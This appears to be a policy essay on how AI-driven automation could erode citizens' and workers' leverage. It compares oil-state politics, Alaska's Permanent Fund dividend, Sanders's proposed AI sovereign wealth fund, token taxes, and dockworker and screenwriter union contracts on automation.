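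Kuwait's government remained partly accountable despite its oil wealth. Kuwaitis have elected a parliament, with interruptions, since 1963, and its members have questioned ministers and forced some out. But in May 2024 the emir, Kuwait's hereditary ruler, dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. A king who needed parliament to approve taxes would have risked his income by doing this, but the emir still had his oil revenue.

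The contrast fits a wider finding about economic growth. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) found that resource wealth was associated with slower growth in countries whose institutions made it easy to get rich by grabbing wealth, for instance through corruption, but not in countries whose institutions rewarded producing it. They did not study whether governments remained accountable, though a state that can stop officials from stealing oil money probably already has some accountability.

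Comparing two countries can't establish that early democracy made the difference. Norway and Kuwait also have different neighbours, religions and colonial histories, any of which might matter. Norway was also fairly rich before it found oil, and Ross's model suggests that wealth offers some protection. It predicts that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points on his ten-point scale if average income were $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Norway had both early democracy and wealth, so we can't tell from its history whether a poor democracy or a rich autocracy would have done as well.

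### Provision without power, and work without rights

The Gulf monarchies are Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Their citizens generally receive free schooling, free health care and cheap fuel, and many have well-paid government jobs. Yet most citizens have very little say in who governs them or how, so generous provision is not enough to make a government accountable.

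Migrants do much of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, many of them labourers from South Asia. Their right to stay has traditionally depended on a sponsor, usually their employer, and hardly any can become citizens. Both economies would stop without them, yet they cannot vote and have few ways to enforce their legal rights.

Employers depend on migrant workers but can replace any one of them with a new recruit from abroad, so the workers have little leverage. A bricklayer who stops work can lose his job and his right to stay in the country. If all the bricklayers stopped at once, they could do enormous damage, but they face the same coordination problem as the two groups in Weingast's game, and the authorities make it harder to solve. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates bar migrants from forming trade unions. When migrant workers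 protested in Doha in August 2022 over unpaid wages, Qatar detained some of them and deported several.

Qatar loosened its sponsorship rules in 2020 and introduced a minimum wage that covered migrants, after years of criticism from foreign trade unions and human rights groups ahead of the 2022 football World Cup. These outsiders had leverage because they could embarrass the government, while the building workers had little of their own. AI could leave many workers elsewhere with similarly little leverage by giving their employers a cheap substitute.

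Oil wealth alone can't explain why citizens, who do less of the work, get so much. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, an oil state in central Africa. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents, and each had had a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, 159 of every 1,000 children born in 1971 died young, but by 2010 only nine did. In Equatorial Guinea, the figure fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. Most people in Equatorial Guinea remained very poor while the president's circle controlled the oil money.

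Eibl and Hertog think the difference comes from rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who face a credible threat of one build welfare states to prevent it, while others can keep the money. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion in the south. Like Bismarck, he offered people welfare without giving them control of the government. Omanis are much better off than Equatorial Guineans as a result, but they can't vote out a ruler who decides to close the clinics. If AI made revolts easy to detect and put down, a ruler in the sultan's position would have less reason to keep the clinics open.

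### Where oil is a poor guide to AI

A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need its citizens' taxes, but it still needs oil workers and soldiers. Iran under the Shah spent much of its oil wealth on the military. In late 1978 its oil workers went on strike and cut off most of its oil exports. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the Shah's government fell. If AI systems could run the oil terminals and do the soldiers' jobs, a government in the same position might survive, so the history of oil states may understate the risk from AI.

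AI might also be less dangerous than oil, or dangerous in another way, because most AI income goes to private companies, whereas most oil income in exporting countries has gone to governments since the 1970s. A government that doesn't own the source of the money can spend it on patronage or police only if it can tax it. In Andersen and Ross's data, oil producers became democratic about as often as other countries before 1980, and private companies kept most of the oil rent for most of that period.

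AI companies may be difficult to tax. In the 1950s, oil companies kept profits out of producing countries partly through transfer pricing, which means setting the prices at which one part of a company sells to another so that profits appear where the company wants them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, warn that AI companies can do something similar by transferring ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries. Norway can tax oil companies' profits at 78% partly because the companies can't move the North Sea oil fields. An AI company can transfer ownership of a model with some paperwork, though moving a data centre would be much harder.

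Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so many other governments could lose revenue from taxes on wages without gaining much from AI. Unlike the oil states, they would be short of money and might depend heavily on the few companies that could still pay taxes. Those companies could threaten to leave, which would give them some of the leverage that taxpayers used to have.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI where people use it. Under their *token tax*, companies would owe a percentage surcharge on sales of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and that companies already use to calculate bills. The tax would apply only to sales to final customers, so it would bring in more money where residents had more to spend. A government that relied on it would still need its people as customers even if nobody needed them as workers. But if those people no longer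 earned wages, some of their income might have to come from the same government.

A government could also take over the AI companies, as oil states took over their oil industries. That would give it access to the profits, which could pay for generous public services, but it would bring the country closer to the conditions in which oil seems to have helped autocrats stay in power. Norway shows that a state can own great wealth and remain accountable to its public, but Norwegians kept working and paying taxes while the country's oil fund grew.

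## Public funds that pay citizens: Alaska and the 2026 AI bill

Alaska, like Norway, saves part of its oil money in a public fund, but also pays some of the fund's earnings directly to almost every resident each year. The state's constitution protects the savings but not the payment, which depends on the annual budget. In 2016 a governor cut the payment roughly in half. Senator Bernie Sanders now cites Alaska as a precedent for a national fund that would own a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies, so it matters which of Alaska's promises held and why.

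### What Alaska's constitution protects

Alaskans voted in 1976 to amend the state constitution and create the Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals must go into it. The state may use that money, called the *principal*, only for investments that earn an income.

The Alaska Supreme Court explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the state's original constitution banned reserving revenue for particular purposes because its drafters wanted the legislature and the governor to keep control of spending. Voters relaxed the ban for the fund because they wanted to save for the future and stop politicians from wasting the expected surge in oil money. A government that wants to spend the principal now has to amend the constitution again, which requires voters' approval.

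The amendment gives the fund's income much less protection. Income goes into the general budget unless a law provides otherwise. In 1980 the legislature decided to pay some of it to residents, with more for people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court ruled that paying longer-term residents more was unconstitutional discrimination, so the first dividends, in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone eligible. Supporters hoped dividends would give Alaskans a personal stake in looking after the fund, according to Fortune (2025). A payment that reaches everyone at about the same time could also help people act together because they all notice when it shrinks, making it similar to a focal point in Weingast's account.

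Under a statute, officials calculated the payment by taking 21% of the fund's total net income over the previous five years and dividing half of that amount among eligible residents. For example, a hypothetical fund that earned $10 billion over five years would pay out $1.05 billion, or $1,750 each to 600,000 people.

The legislature followed the formula for more than 30 years. But it voted each year to transfer the money, apparently to avoid breaking the ban on reserved revenue, and governors could veto that transfer.

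### The 2016 veto

In May 2016 the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Alaska was short of money after oil prices fell, and Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut the amount to about $696 million. Overriding such a veto requires the votes of three-quarters of the 60 legislators, so any 16 can keep a cut in place. The legislature met in July but did not hold an override vote, and residents got $1,022 each, about half of what they had expected.

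State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" in the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to make the dividend automatic, so that the money would go out each year without a vote and the governor could not cut it.

The court ruled against them in August 2017. It held that the exception voters had made covered only money going into the fund, not income coming out. The dividend was therefore ordinary spending, which the legislature had to approve and the governor could reduce. The judges added that the merits of the dividend were irrelevant to the question.

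The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker defended the cut as necessary so that Alaska could keep paying dividends. A critic quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* complained that the governor could now ignore a law that required the payment, and that the legislature could do the same, as it soon did.

In 2018, Walker dropped out of his race for re-election, and voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. An Alaskan governor can reduce spending that the legislature has approved but can't add to it. A governor could therefore cut the dividend alone, but restoring it also required a majority in both chambers, which Dunleavy rarely got.

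### Dividends against schools

In 2018 the legislature also passed a law limiting how much it could withdraw from the fund each year. The limit is now 5% of the fund's average value over several recent years, so if that average is $80 billion, the legislature can withdraw $4 billion. This makes it harder to drain the fund's earnings in a bad year, but because the limit is a statute, a later legislature could change it by an ordinary vote. The law also does not set how much of the money goes to residents.

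Legislators have mostly spent the withdrawal from Alaska's Permanent Fund on services. In 2023 and 2024 they kept 75% of it for services and put 25% into dividends, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). In 2025 they set the dividend at $1,000, when the old formula would have produced about $3,800. Adjusted for inflation, it was the lowest since 1982, Sabbatini reported in the *Juneau Independent*. The latest payment is $1,200, including $200 of "energy relief", according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Legislators could afford the extra $200 because war in Iran had raised oil prices.

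The fund now pays for 50 to 60% of the state's operations in an ordinary year, according to the Juneau Independent. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so a larger dividend leaves less for services unless the state draws on its savings. In 2026 a state House committee proposed a dividend of about $3,800, which would have required a three-quarters vote to take nearly $1.5 billion from a separate savings account, around half its balance. Three Republicans from the minority joined the majority to remove the withdrawal, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). One of them, Jeremy Bynum, said the state couldn't afford it.

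Bert Stedman, who helps write the Senate's budget, said he would rather repair schools that were "literally falling apart", according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). Senate President Gary Stevens argued that Alaskans already get a second dividend, because without the fund's money they would have to pay an income or sales tax.

These benefits don't fall equally, though. Economists compare a dividend cut to a regressive tax, which takes a larger share of income from poorer people. A $1,000 cut takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income. A rich Alaskan may well prefer a smaller dividend to an income tax. So although everyone can see the cut, residents don't agree that it is an abuse worth resisting, and Weingast's two groups needed that agreement.

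Voters still have some influence. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, but they have not gone back to the formula, even though it is still law.

If AI did most of the work in Alaska, the protection for the fund's principal could survive, since courts can rule a withdrawal unlawful without anyone going on strike, though officials would still have to obey the ruling. Dividends would matter much more to people without wages, who might then vote on that issue above all others. But the state could not easily raise money by taxing wages, so the same fund would have to pay for both the dividend and the schools.

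Some Alaskans want to put the dividend in the constitution too. A group of legislators recommended this in 2021, along with protection for the whole fund and a stricter spending limit. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who helped lead the group and ran for governor in 2026, wants to amend the fund's clause. In *The fiscal amendment* (2026), Brad Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, warns that protecting only the fund would secure the government's revenue but leave families' payments at risk.

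### Half of every large AI company

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Each company would pay a tax in its own shares, enough to give the government half of the company.

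The companies would have to create new shares to pay it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. Its existing owners would keep their shares, but those would make up only half of the company. Anthropic, which investors recently valued at $965 billion, would give up shares worth about $480 billion at that price. A company with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing until it grew past the threshold.

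Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that later issued more shares would owe the fund a matching number to keep the public's stake from shrinking. Companies with other businesses would get 90 days to separate them from the AI business. A company that underpaid the tax would face a rate of 60% instead of 50%.

*Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), a law journal article, proposed taxing AI companies in shares before the bill did. The Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that the AI company OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and that President Donald Trump has mused about a government stake. Sanders goes much further because he wants the public to have votes as well as income.

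A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast those votes and choose the fund's representatives on each company's board. With half of the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholder votes, but it would need at least one other shareholder to agree before it could pass one.

Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, judged in 2026 that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill had no cosponsors the day after Sanders introduced it, according to Columbia Gorge News, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed it as in committee in mid-August.

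### What the fund would pay

Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office says paying out 5% a year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. A 4% payout, between Norway's 3% and Alaska's 5%, would be $280 billion a year, or about $820 for each of 340 million people.

Americans earn more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, or over $35,000 for every resident, including children. A yearly payment of $820 per person would replace less than 3% of that. Replacing all of it at a 4% payout would take a fund of about $300 trillion, more than 40 times Sanders's estimate. A family of four would notice an extra $3,280 a year, but it wouldn't be enough to live on.

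Even that sum assumes that the fund has the cash. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from the companies' dividends. The fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $2 for every $1 that reached it, or $560 billion a year. Fast-growing technology companies often pay little or no dividend because they prefer to spend the money on expansion.

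The estimate also uses share prices from before any such law. Investors might pay less for shares in a company once a public commission could block its decisions.

Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money if the AI boom ended in a crash. This is true in that the government would not have paid for the shares. But if the shares lost half their value, a 4% payout would fall to about $410 per person, and anyone who had come to rely on the money would be worse off.

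Congress could reduce the payment even in a good year. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year. An authorisation permits spending, but Congress normally has to pass a separate law to provide the money. Congress would also choose how much to spend on cash payments and how much on health care, education or housing. The payment would therefore depend on political decisions each year, much as Alaska's does.

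The fund would have weaker protection than Alaska's. A later Congress could pass an ordinary law ordering the commission to sell the shares or abolishing the fund. Sanders uses Alaska as a precedent, but the Alaskan dividends listed in the bill fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

### Property, presidents and jobs

The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) argues that the tax amounts to seizing property. Sanders replies that AI companies built their products from books, art, computer code and other work by millions of people, often without permission, so the public deserves a share of the proceeds. Shareholders would probably sue. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation, and courts would have to decide whether a tax of half a company counts as a tax. They could therefore prevent Congress from creating the fund, though they might also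 protect it once it existed.

Another objection is that employment figures do not show mass job losses, so there may be no lost wages to replace. *Reason* also argues that AI already benefits most Americans, pointing to their retirement savings. These are good reasons to doubt that the country needs the fund now. But if people lose their leverage when they lose their work, waiting for the losses to appear could leave them too weak to demand a share. Alaskans protected their fund's principal in 1976, before most of the oil money arrived. By the time of the dividend dispute, they faced a state that had come to depend on the fund.

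People who distrust presidents have more reason to worry about the commission, because a president who controlled it would have half the votes in every large AI company in the country. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026), *Reason* argues that governments elsewhere have misused public funds. It says that Vladimir Putin is draining Russia's fund to pay for his war in Ukraine and that Iran has used its own to finance armed groups. The magazine thinks abuse on that scale is unlikely in America, but it says hundreds of billions of dollars could still tempt officials.

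Sanders's bill includes several safeguards. The president would have to choose commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four of the seven could belong to one party. Commissioners would serve for five years, could not own shares in the companies, and could not work for them for five years afterwards. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

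Two of these safeguards seem weaker than they first appear. The Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House the other three, and both usually come from their chamber's majority party. If one party held Congress and the presidency, it could control every list, although Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. The minority would only have a right to be consulted on some of them. The first seven terms would also begin and end at about the same time, so one president could choose the whole commission.

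Protection against removal may not hold either. The Federal Trade Commission's law contains the same three grounds for removal, but in March 2025 Trump dismissed two of its members without relying on any of them. The dismissals led to a Supreme Court case over whether Congress may protect commissioners in this way.

The commission would have to publish its votes every three months, so the public could at least see what it did. But citizens could not remove a commissioner or vote the shares themselves.

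### Returns or restraint

Shares would give the public's representatives leverage that does not depend on anyone's work. A company that had automated every job would still need shareholders' votes to elect directors or approve a merger, and the fund could withhold half of those votes. But the public would also earn more when the companies did, including when they made money by replacing workers.

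Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans to replace 100,000 employees with AI, and that this would raise its value by $100 billion. The fund's half of the gain would be $50 billion. At a 4% payout, that is $2 billion a year, or about $6 for each American. If the commission blocked the plan, 100,000 people would keep their jobs, and hardly anyone would object to going without the $6. But if it blocked 100 plans of this size, each American would go without nearly $600 a year, and a public that relied on the payments might want the commission to stop.

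The bill's goals for the commission are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Maximising profit is not among them, and no one could sue the fund's representatives on company boards for putting these goals above profit. But Congress would have to answer to voters whenever the payment fell. It also writes the labour and safety laws for these companies, and would have less reason to make them strict if half of the profits were public money. Norway limits this conflict of interest by investing its fund abroad, mostly in small stakes.

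Anthropic's proposal for a national fund has the same difficulty. The bill quotes its aim to "shape the sector's behavior and distribute AI-derived wealth more equitably". A fund can do both only when the behaviour it promotes is also profitable, or when its beneficiaries accept a smaller payment. One way to reduce the conflict would be to give the fund non-voting shares and leave restraint to a separate regulator whose budget did not depend on the companies' profits. That would also prevent a president from gaining control of half of the shareholder votes in the industry, but it would give up the leverage Sanders most wants.

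The fund would own half of every rival company, and the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, objects that a single owner with representatives on competing companies' boards would weaken competition. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competitors' behaviour. But he also wants the public to be able to slow AI down. If the commission told one company to delay a risky product, its rivals could go ahead, and if it told all of them to wait, it might break the ban on coordination. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a law that sets the same safety rule for every company, which it can do without owning shares.

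### Taxing AI use, or providing services directly

A government could also raise money from AI without owning the companies, and it could provide services instead of cash. Different people would have the power to cut the benefits under each arrangement.

| What people get | Who could cut it | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska's principal | Legislators and voters, by amending the constitution | Voters, who can reject an amendment, and courts, which can block unlawful spending |
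| Alaska's dividend | Legislators, or the governor by veto | Three-quarters of legislators in the case of a veto; otherwise voters at the next election |
| The AI fund's shares | Congress and the president, by passing a new law | Either chamber of Congress, by refusing to pass it; voters |
| The AI fund's payments | Congress, by providing less money; companies, by paying smaller dividends | Voters; the commission, through its votes |
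| Money from a token tax | Congress, by lowering the rate or spending the money elsewhere; companies, by avoiding the tax | Voters; tax officials and courts |
| Schools and health care | Legislators and governors, or officials who neglect them | Voters, staff and sometimes courts |
| Public computing | Legislators, or whoever runs the data centre | Voters and courts, if the operator obeys them |

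The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, a percentage surcharge on AI sales to final customers, would bring in cash from the start, whether or not AI companies paid dividends. It also would not give a president votes on a company's board. But to match the $280 billion calculated above, a 10% surcharge would need $2.8 trillion of taxable sales a year, far more than the industry sells today. A business that ran a free AI model on its own computers might buy no tokens, so the law would need another way to tax it.

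A token tax would create a milder version of the fund's conflict of interest. The government would earn more when people used more AI, whether or not that put others out of work. But the government could restrict a dangerous product without reducing the value of its own investments, and the tax would make AI slightly more expensive compared with human workers. If the revenue went into the general budget, however, nobody would have a claim on any particular part of it. Alaskans at least know what the formula would have paid them. A token tax would need a similar published formula for voters to hold legislators to, though Alaska's experience suggests that legislators could still ignore it.

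An advantage of cash over public services is that people can decide how to use it, whether on rent, a lawyer or a newspaper that criticises the government. They also know at once when the amount falls, whereas a school can decline for years without anyone voting to cut it. An investigation by ProPublica, KYUK and NPR found that Alaska had badly underfunded maintenance at state-owned schools and left many of them in disrepair, even though the state's constitution requires the legislature to maintain public schools. A government that provides a service can also decide what the service is for, as Paglayan's history of schooling shows.

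A governor can veto money for services as well as cash payments. In June 2026 Governor Dunleavy vetoed $89.5 million from Alaska's budget, including money for health care and child care, but left school funding alone (Stone 2026, *Gov. Dunleavy vetoes $89.5M from Alaska budget but leaves school funding intact*). Still, a service can be worth far more to a sick person than an equal share of its cost paid in cash. In a country of 340 million people, $280 billion would give everyone about $820, or provide $28,000 each towards treating 10 million seriously ill patients.

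Public computing might give people bargaining power as well as a service. Each resident could have a right to a share of a public data centre's capacity and rent it to businesses. If AI did most of the work, that capacity would be valuable, and residents could withhold it as workers now withhold labour. But the operator would hold the real leverage if it could switch off a person's share, either by its own choice or on a government's orders.

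Schools and hospitals also have staff, who can expose neglect and refuse to work. A government that cuts a cash payment faces opposition only from the people who receive it, but one that cuts a hospital's budget may also face a strike by its nurses. If AI systems and robots replaced the nurses, patients would lose that protection as well as human care, and would have to rely on votes and courts, as people who depend on a dividend do.

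## Union contracts on automation: dockworkers and screenwriters

A public fund can support people after employers stop needing their work, but a union has to bargain while a strike would still hurt the employer. In the United States, West Coast dockworkers accepted machinery in return for money in 1960, East and Gulf Coast dockworkers kept a ban on fully automated ports in 2025, and Hollywood writers won rules about pay and credit for scripts involving AI. These agreements last only a few years, so what workers can win at each renewal depends on how much the employer still needs them.

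### What a strike is worth

In an invented example, a port brings in 100 a month, and a strike stops all of it. Neither side gets anything until they agree, so they split the 100 equally and the workers get 50. Then the owner installs machines that can bring in 60 without any workers. A strike would now stop only 40 of the 100. The workers get half of that, or 20, and the owner keeps 80. The port still earns 100 and nobody has lost a job, but the workers' pay has fallen by more than half.

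Each side in this example keeps what it would have during a strike, and they split the rest equally. Real bargaining is less tidy, because strikers have rent to pay and a large company can often wait longer. But the example helps explain why some small groups of workers do so well. Suppose a full strike also forced the owner to pay customers 40 for late cargo. He would lose 40 instead of taking in 100, so 140 would be at stake, and the workers would get 70.

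Workers' bargaining power also depends on whether the machines need operators. If 50 workers share the original 50, they get 1 each. If the machines needed ten operators, the other 40 workers would lose their jobs, but the ten could still stop the whole port, so they could bargain for the same 50 and get 5 each. If the machines needed no operators, nobody would have that power.

### What American law requires

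Employers can also keep operating during a strike by bringing in other workers. When telegraph operators at Mackay Radio in San Francisco walked out, the company replaced them with staff from its offices in other cities. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that an employer may fill strikers' jobs and need not dismiss the replacements when the strike ends. The company lost the case because it had refused to take back some strikers who were active in the union.

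Later decisions gave replaced strikers a right to return when suitable jobs open up. If software has taken over the work, there may never be an opening. Employers can't permanently replace people who strike over illegal treatment, but that protection doesn't usually cover strikes over pay or automation.

The law also requires employers to negotiate with a union before making some decisions. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer had replaced its maintenance staff with an outside contractor to save money. The Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturer should have bargained first, because the contractor's employees were doing the same work in the same plant and the company had not changed its basic operation. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted to limit the scope of the ruling. He gave investment in labour-saving machinery as an example of a decision employers should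 be free to make alone.

*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) moved the law closer to Stewart's view. A cleaning company had ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home and dismissed its workers there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. In a footnote, it declined to express a view on automation.

The Supreme Court has not settled whether an employer must bargain before it automates, and AI makes the question harder. A port that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on new cranes looks like Stewart's example. A company that dismisses its customer-service staff and pays a software firm to answer the same questions looks more like Fibreboard, because it has bought the same work from a different supplier without investing much capital.

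Even when the duty to bargain applies, an employer only has to negotiate in good faith. It doesn't have to agree, and after a genuine deadlock it can go ahead with its plan. A union that wants to stop a machine therefore needs a promise in its contract and enough leverage to get one.

### Money for machines on the West Coast

West Coast dockworkers once had rules that limited the size of loads and set how many men handled them. Some cargo had to be handled twice for no practical reason. In October 1960 their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), gave up most of these rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men", but employers still could not make individual workers do an onerous amount of work.

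In return, employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million. The total of $29 million would be worth more than $300 million today. Part of the money guaranteed dockworkers a certain number of hours' pay each week if the new methods reduced their work, and part paid for other benefits. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a slump in trade, and if the fund ran short, the payments would shrink.

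To qualify, men had to be fully registered already, and the agreement allowed their number to fall as they left the industry. It protected their incomes but did not guarantee that anyone would replace them.

It also greatly strengthened the employers' position in later disputes. If the two sides could not agree on how many men a new method needed, the employers could use their own number, and the union had to keep its members working, while an arbitrator considered the matter. An unauthorised stoppage could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day, about one day of the employers' contributions, so strikers would have reduced the money available for their own guarantee.

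The agreement ran until July 1966, when the two sides agreed on new terms. AJOT (2023), a transport trade publication, argues that West Coast ports gained a great deal by accepting containers early and that resistance held other ports back. But trade with Asia was also growing quickly, and most of it would have come through the West Coast anyway.

The West Coast union remained powerful with a fairly small membership. By 2002 it had 10,500 members, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. Employers won more freedom to use new technology that year, but agreed to raise the pension for someone with 35 years' service from $39,900 to $63,000 a year. The union's position was similar to that of the ten operators in the invented example, who had more to bargain with than the 50 workers before them.

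That stops being true once the machines can run without operators. In a letter about a terminal in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) presented automation as a continuation of what the union had accepted in 1960. *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, in the magazine Labor Notes, reports that driverless trucks and cranes at the Long Beach Container Terminal now do work that operators do elsewhere.

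### A ban on the East and Gulf coasts

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. In 1960 it too accepted money in return for allowing machines. A month after the West Coast deal, arbitrators in New York ordered employers to pay up to $1 a ton on containers that ILA members had not packed or unpacked. Employers still pay that dollar, though inflation has cut its value by about nine-tenths, and they later added two more. But the ILA has also kept limits on what machines can do.

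In June 2024 the ILA broke off talks over a system that let trucks through port gates automatically. On 1 October its members went on strike for the first time in nearly half a century. They returned after three days, when employers raised their pay offer, but the two sides put off negotiating over automation. Even this short strike made shipping prices surge and caused backlogs of cargo, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025).

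Talks broke down again in November over cranes that stack containers on the quayside largely by themselves. Employers called the cranes semi-automated. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, replied that 95% of their work was fully automated and that the aim was "job elimination", as Recycling Today (2025) reported. The two sides settled in January 2025, about a week before a second strike could have begun, and nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract.

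The top rate of pay will rise from $39 an hour to $63 by the contract's last year. USMX's *Master Contract*, the agreement between the ILA and the employers' association, the United States Maritime Alliance, also bans fully automated terminals and cargo-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It prohibits remote operation of the cranes that load and unload ships. According to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*, the contract also bars automation and AI from clerical work.

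Employers can use more of the disputed stacking cranes as long as an ILA member controls the movement of the cargo. A crane serving ships and trucks at the same time must have its own operator, while local negotiations set the number of operators for cranes serving only ships.

For other new technology, an employer has to notify the union and then negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute. If that also fails, an arbitrator decides. Under the 1960 agreement the employer could act while the arbitrator was deciding, but here it has to wait for the decision. The union can therefore delay a new machine, except for short trials, by six months or more. It can block a machine permanently only if one of the bans covers it.

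An employer that breaks these rules has to pay $10,000 a day, which is about the basic pay for 20 eight-hour shifts at $63 an hour. If a prohibited machine replaced 40 shifts a day, the employer would save more in wages than it paid in penalties, so the penalty alone would not make the rule binding in the sense used here. But if an employer won't admit to a violation, the ILA can stop work. That threat makes the rule binding, but only while the port needs the ILA's members.

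### What the restrictions cost

According to Fortune (2025), employers argue that they need to modernise to keep goods moving and that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. They also say new equipment would make ports safer and let them store more containers on the same land, which would bring in more cargo and create jobs.

Figures in USMX's *2024 Annual Report* give this case some support. Between 2014 and 2024, tonnage at ILA ports rose by 42% and hours worked rose by 43%. Tonnage per hour was about 3.7 in both years, so a decade of investment produced no visible gain in productivity. The comparison is rough because the hours include some work on cargo other than containers.

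The union could cite the same figures as evidence that the restrictions protect jobs. If dockworkers had handled a third more cargo per hour, the ports would have needed about 12 million fewer hours of work in 2024, the equivalent of roughly 6,000 full-time jobs.

Shippers and their customers pay for the higher wages, but the amount per container is modest. If everyone had gone from the old top rate to the new one, employers would have paid an extra $24 for every hour worked in 2024, or about $1.2 billion for the year. That is $6.60 a ton, so a container holding ten tons of shoes would cost an extra $66 to handle. The estimate leaves out overtime and benefits, but it suggests why employers were willing to pay so much to end a strike that was holding up cargo.

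USMX's report also concedes that dockworkers had a fair complaint about pay, since some shipping lines did very well after the pandemic while the old contract failed to keep up with inflation. On automation, it blames politicians for pressuring employers. The strike began five weeks before a presidential election. President Biden could have asked a court to suspend it for 80 days, as President Bush had done during a West Coast dispute in 2002, but he refused. In December, President-elect Donald Trump met the union's leaders, telephoned USMX's chief operating officer to ask for a deal, and publicly supported the ILA. So some of the dockworkers' leverage came from politicians who wanted the votes of people like them.

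### What the writers won

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. AI was one of several issues. The strike ended in late September, and the new contract included an article on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the article's text.

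Under the article, AI is not a writer and its output is not "literary material", the term on which writers' pay and credit depend. Studios usually pay less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, so a studio could try to save money by generating a screenplay with AI and hiring someone to rewrite it. But the agreement requires the studio to tell the writer that AI generated the draft and to pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra that writers get when they start from nothing. The AI draft also can't reduce the writer's credit.

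Unlike the dockworkers' ban, the screenwriters' rule lets studios use the software but removes the cost saving, so they gain little from handing a writer a machine's first draft.

Studios also can't require writers to use AI to write. A writer who wants to use it needs the company's consent, and the result then counts as the writer's own work.

The contract's article on AI is narrower than the union's summary, which says that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". The article defines literary material and sets the terms when a studio hires a writer to work from an AI draft. It does not forbid a studio to film a script that no person wrote. Studios promise only that they won't publish or use AI material to get around the rules on pay and credit. If AI drafts became good enough to shoot without a rewrite, the rule on pay for rewriting them would not help anyone.

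Enforcement may also be difficult, because a writer can't easily tell whether a studio executive's outline came from a chatbot. The union can ask each studio to meet at least twice a year to discuss how it uses AI, and can take a suspected breach to arbitration, but it has to find out about it first.

### The 2026 renewal

The writers' next contract came without a strike. The union and the studios reached a deal in April 2026 after about three weeks of talks, Fortune (2026) reported. In a statement, the studios looked forward to "long-term industry stability". The contract lasts until 1 May 2030, a year longer than usual.

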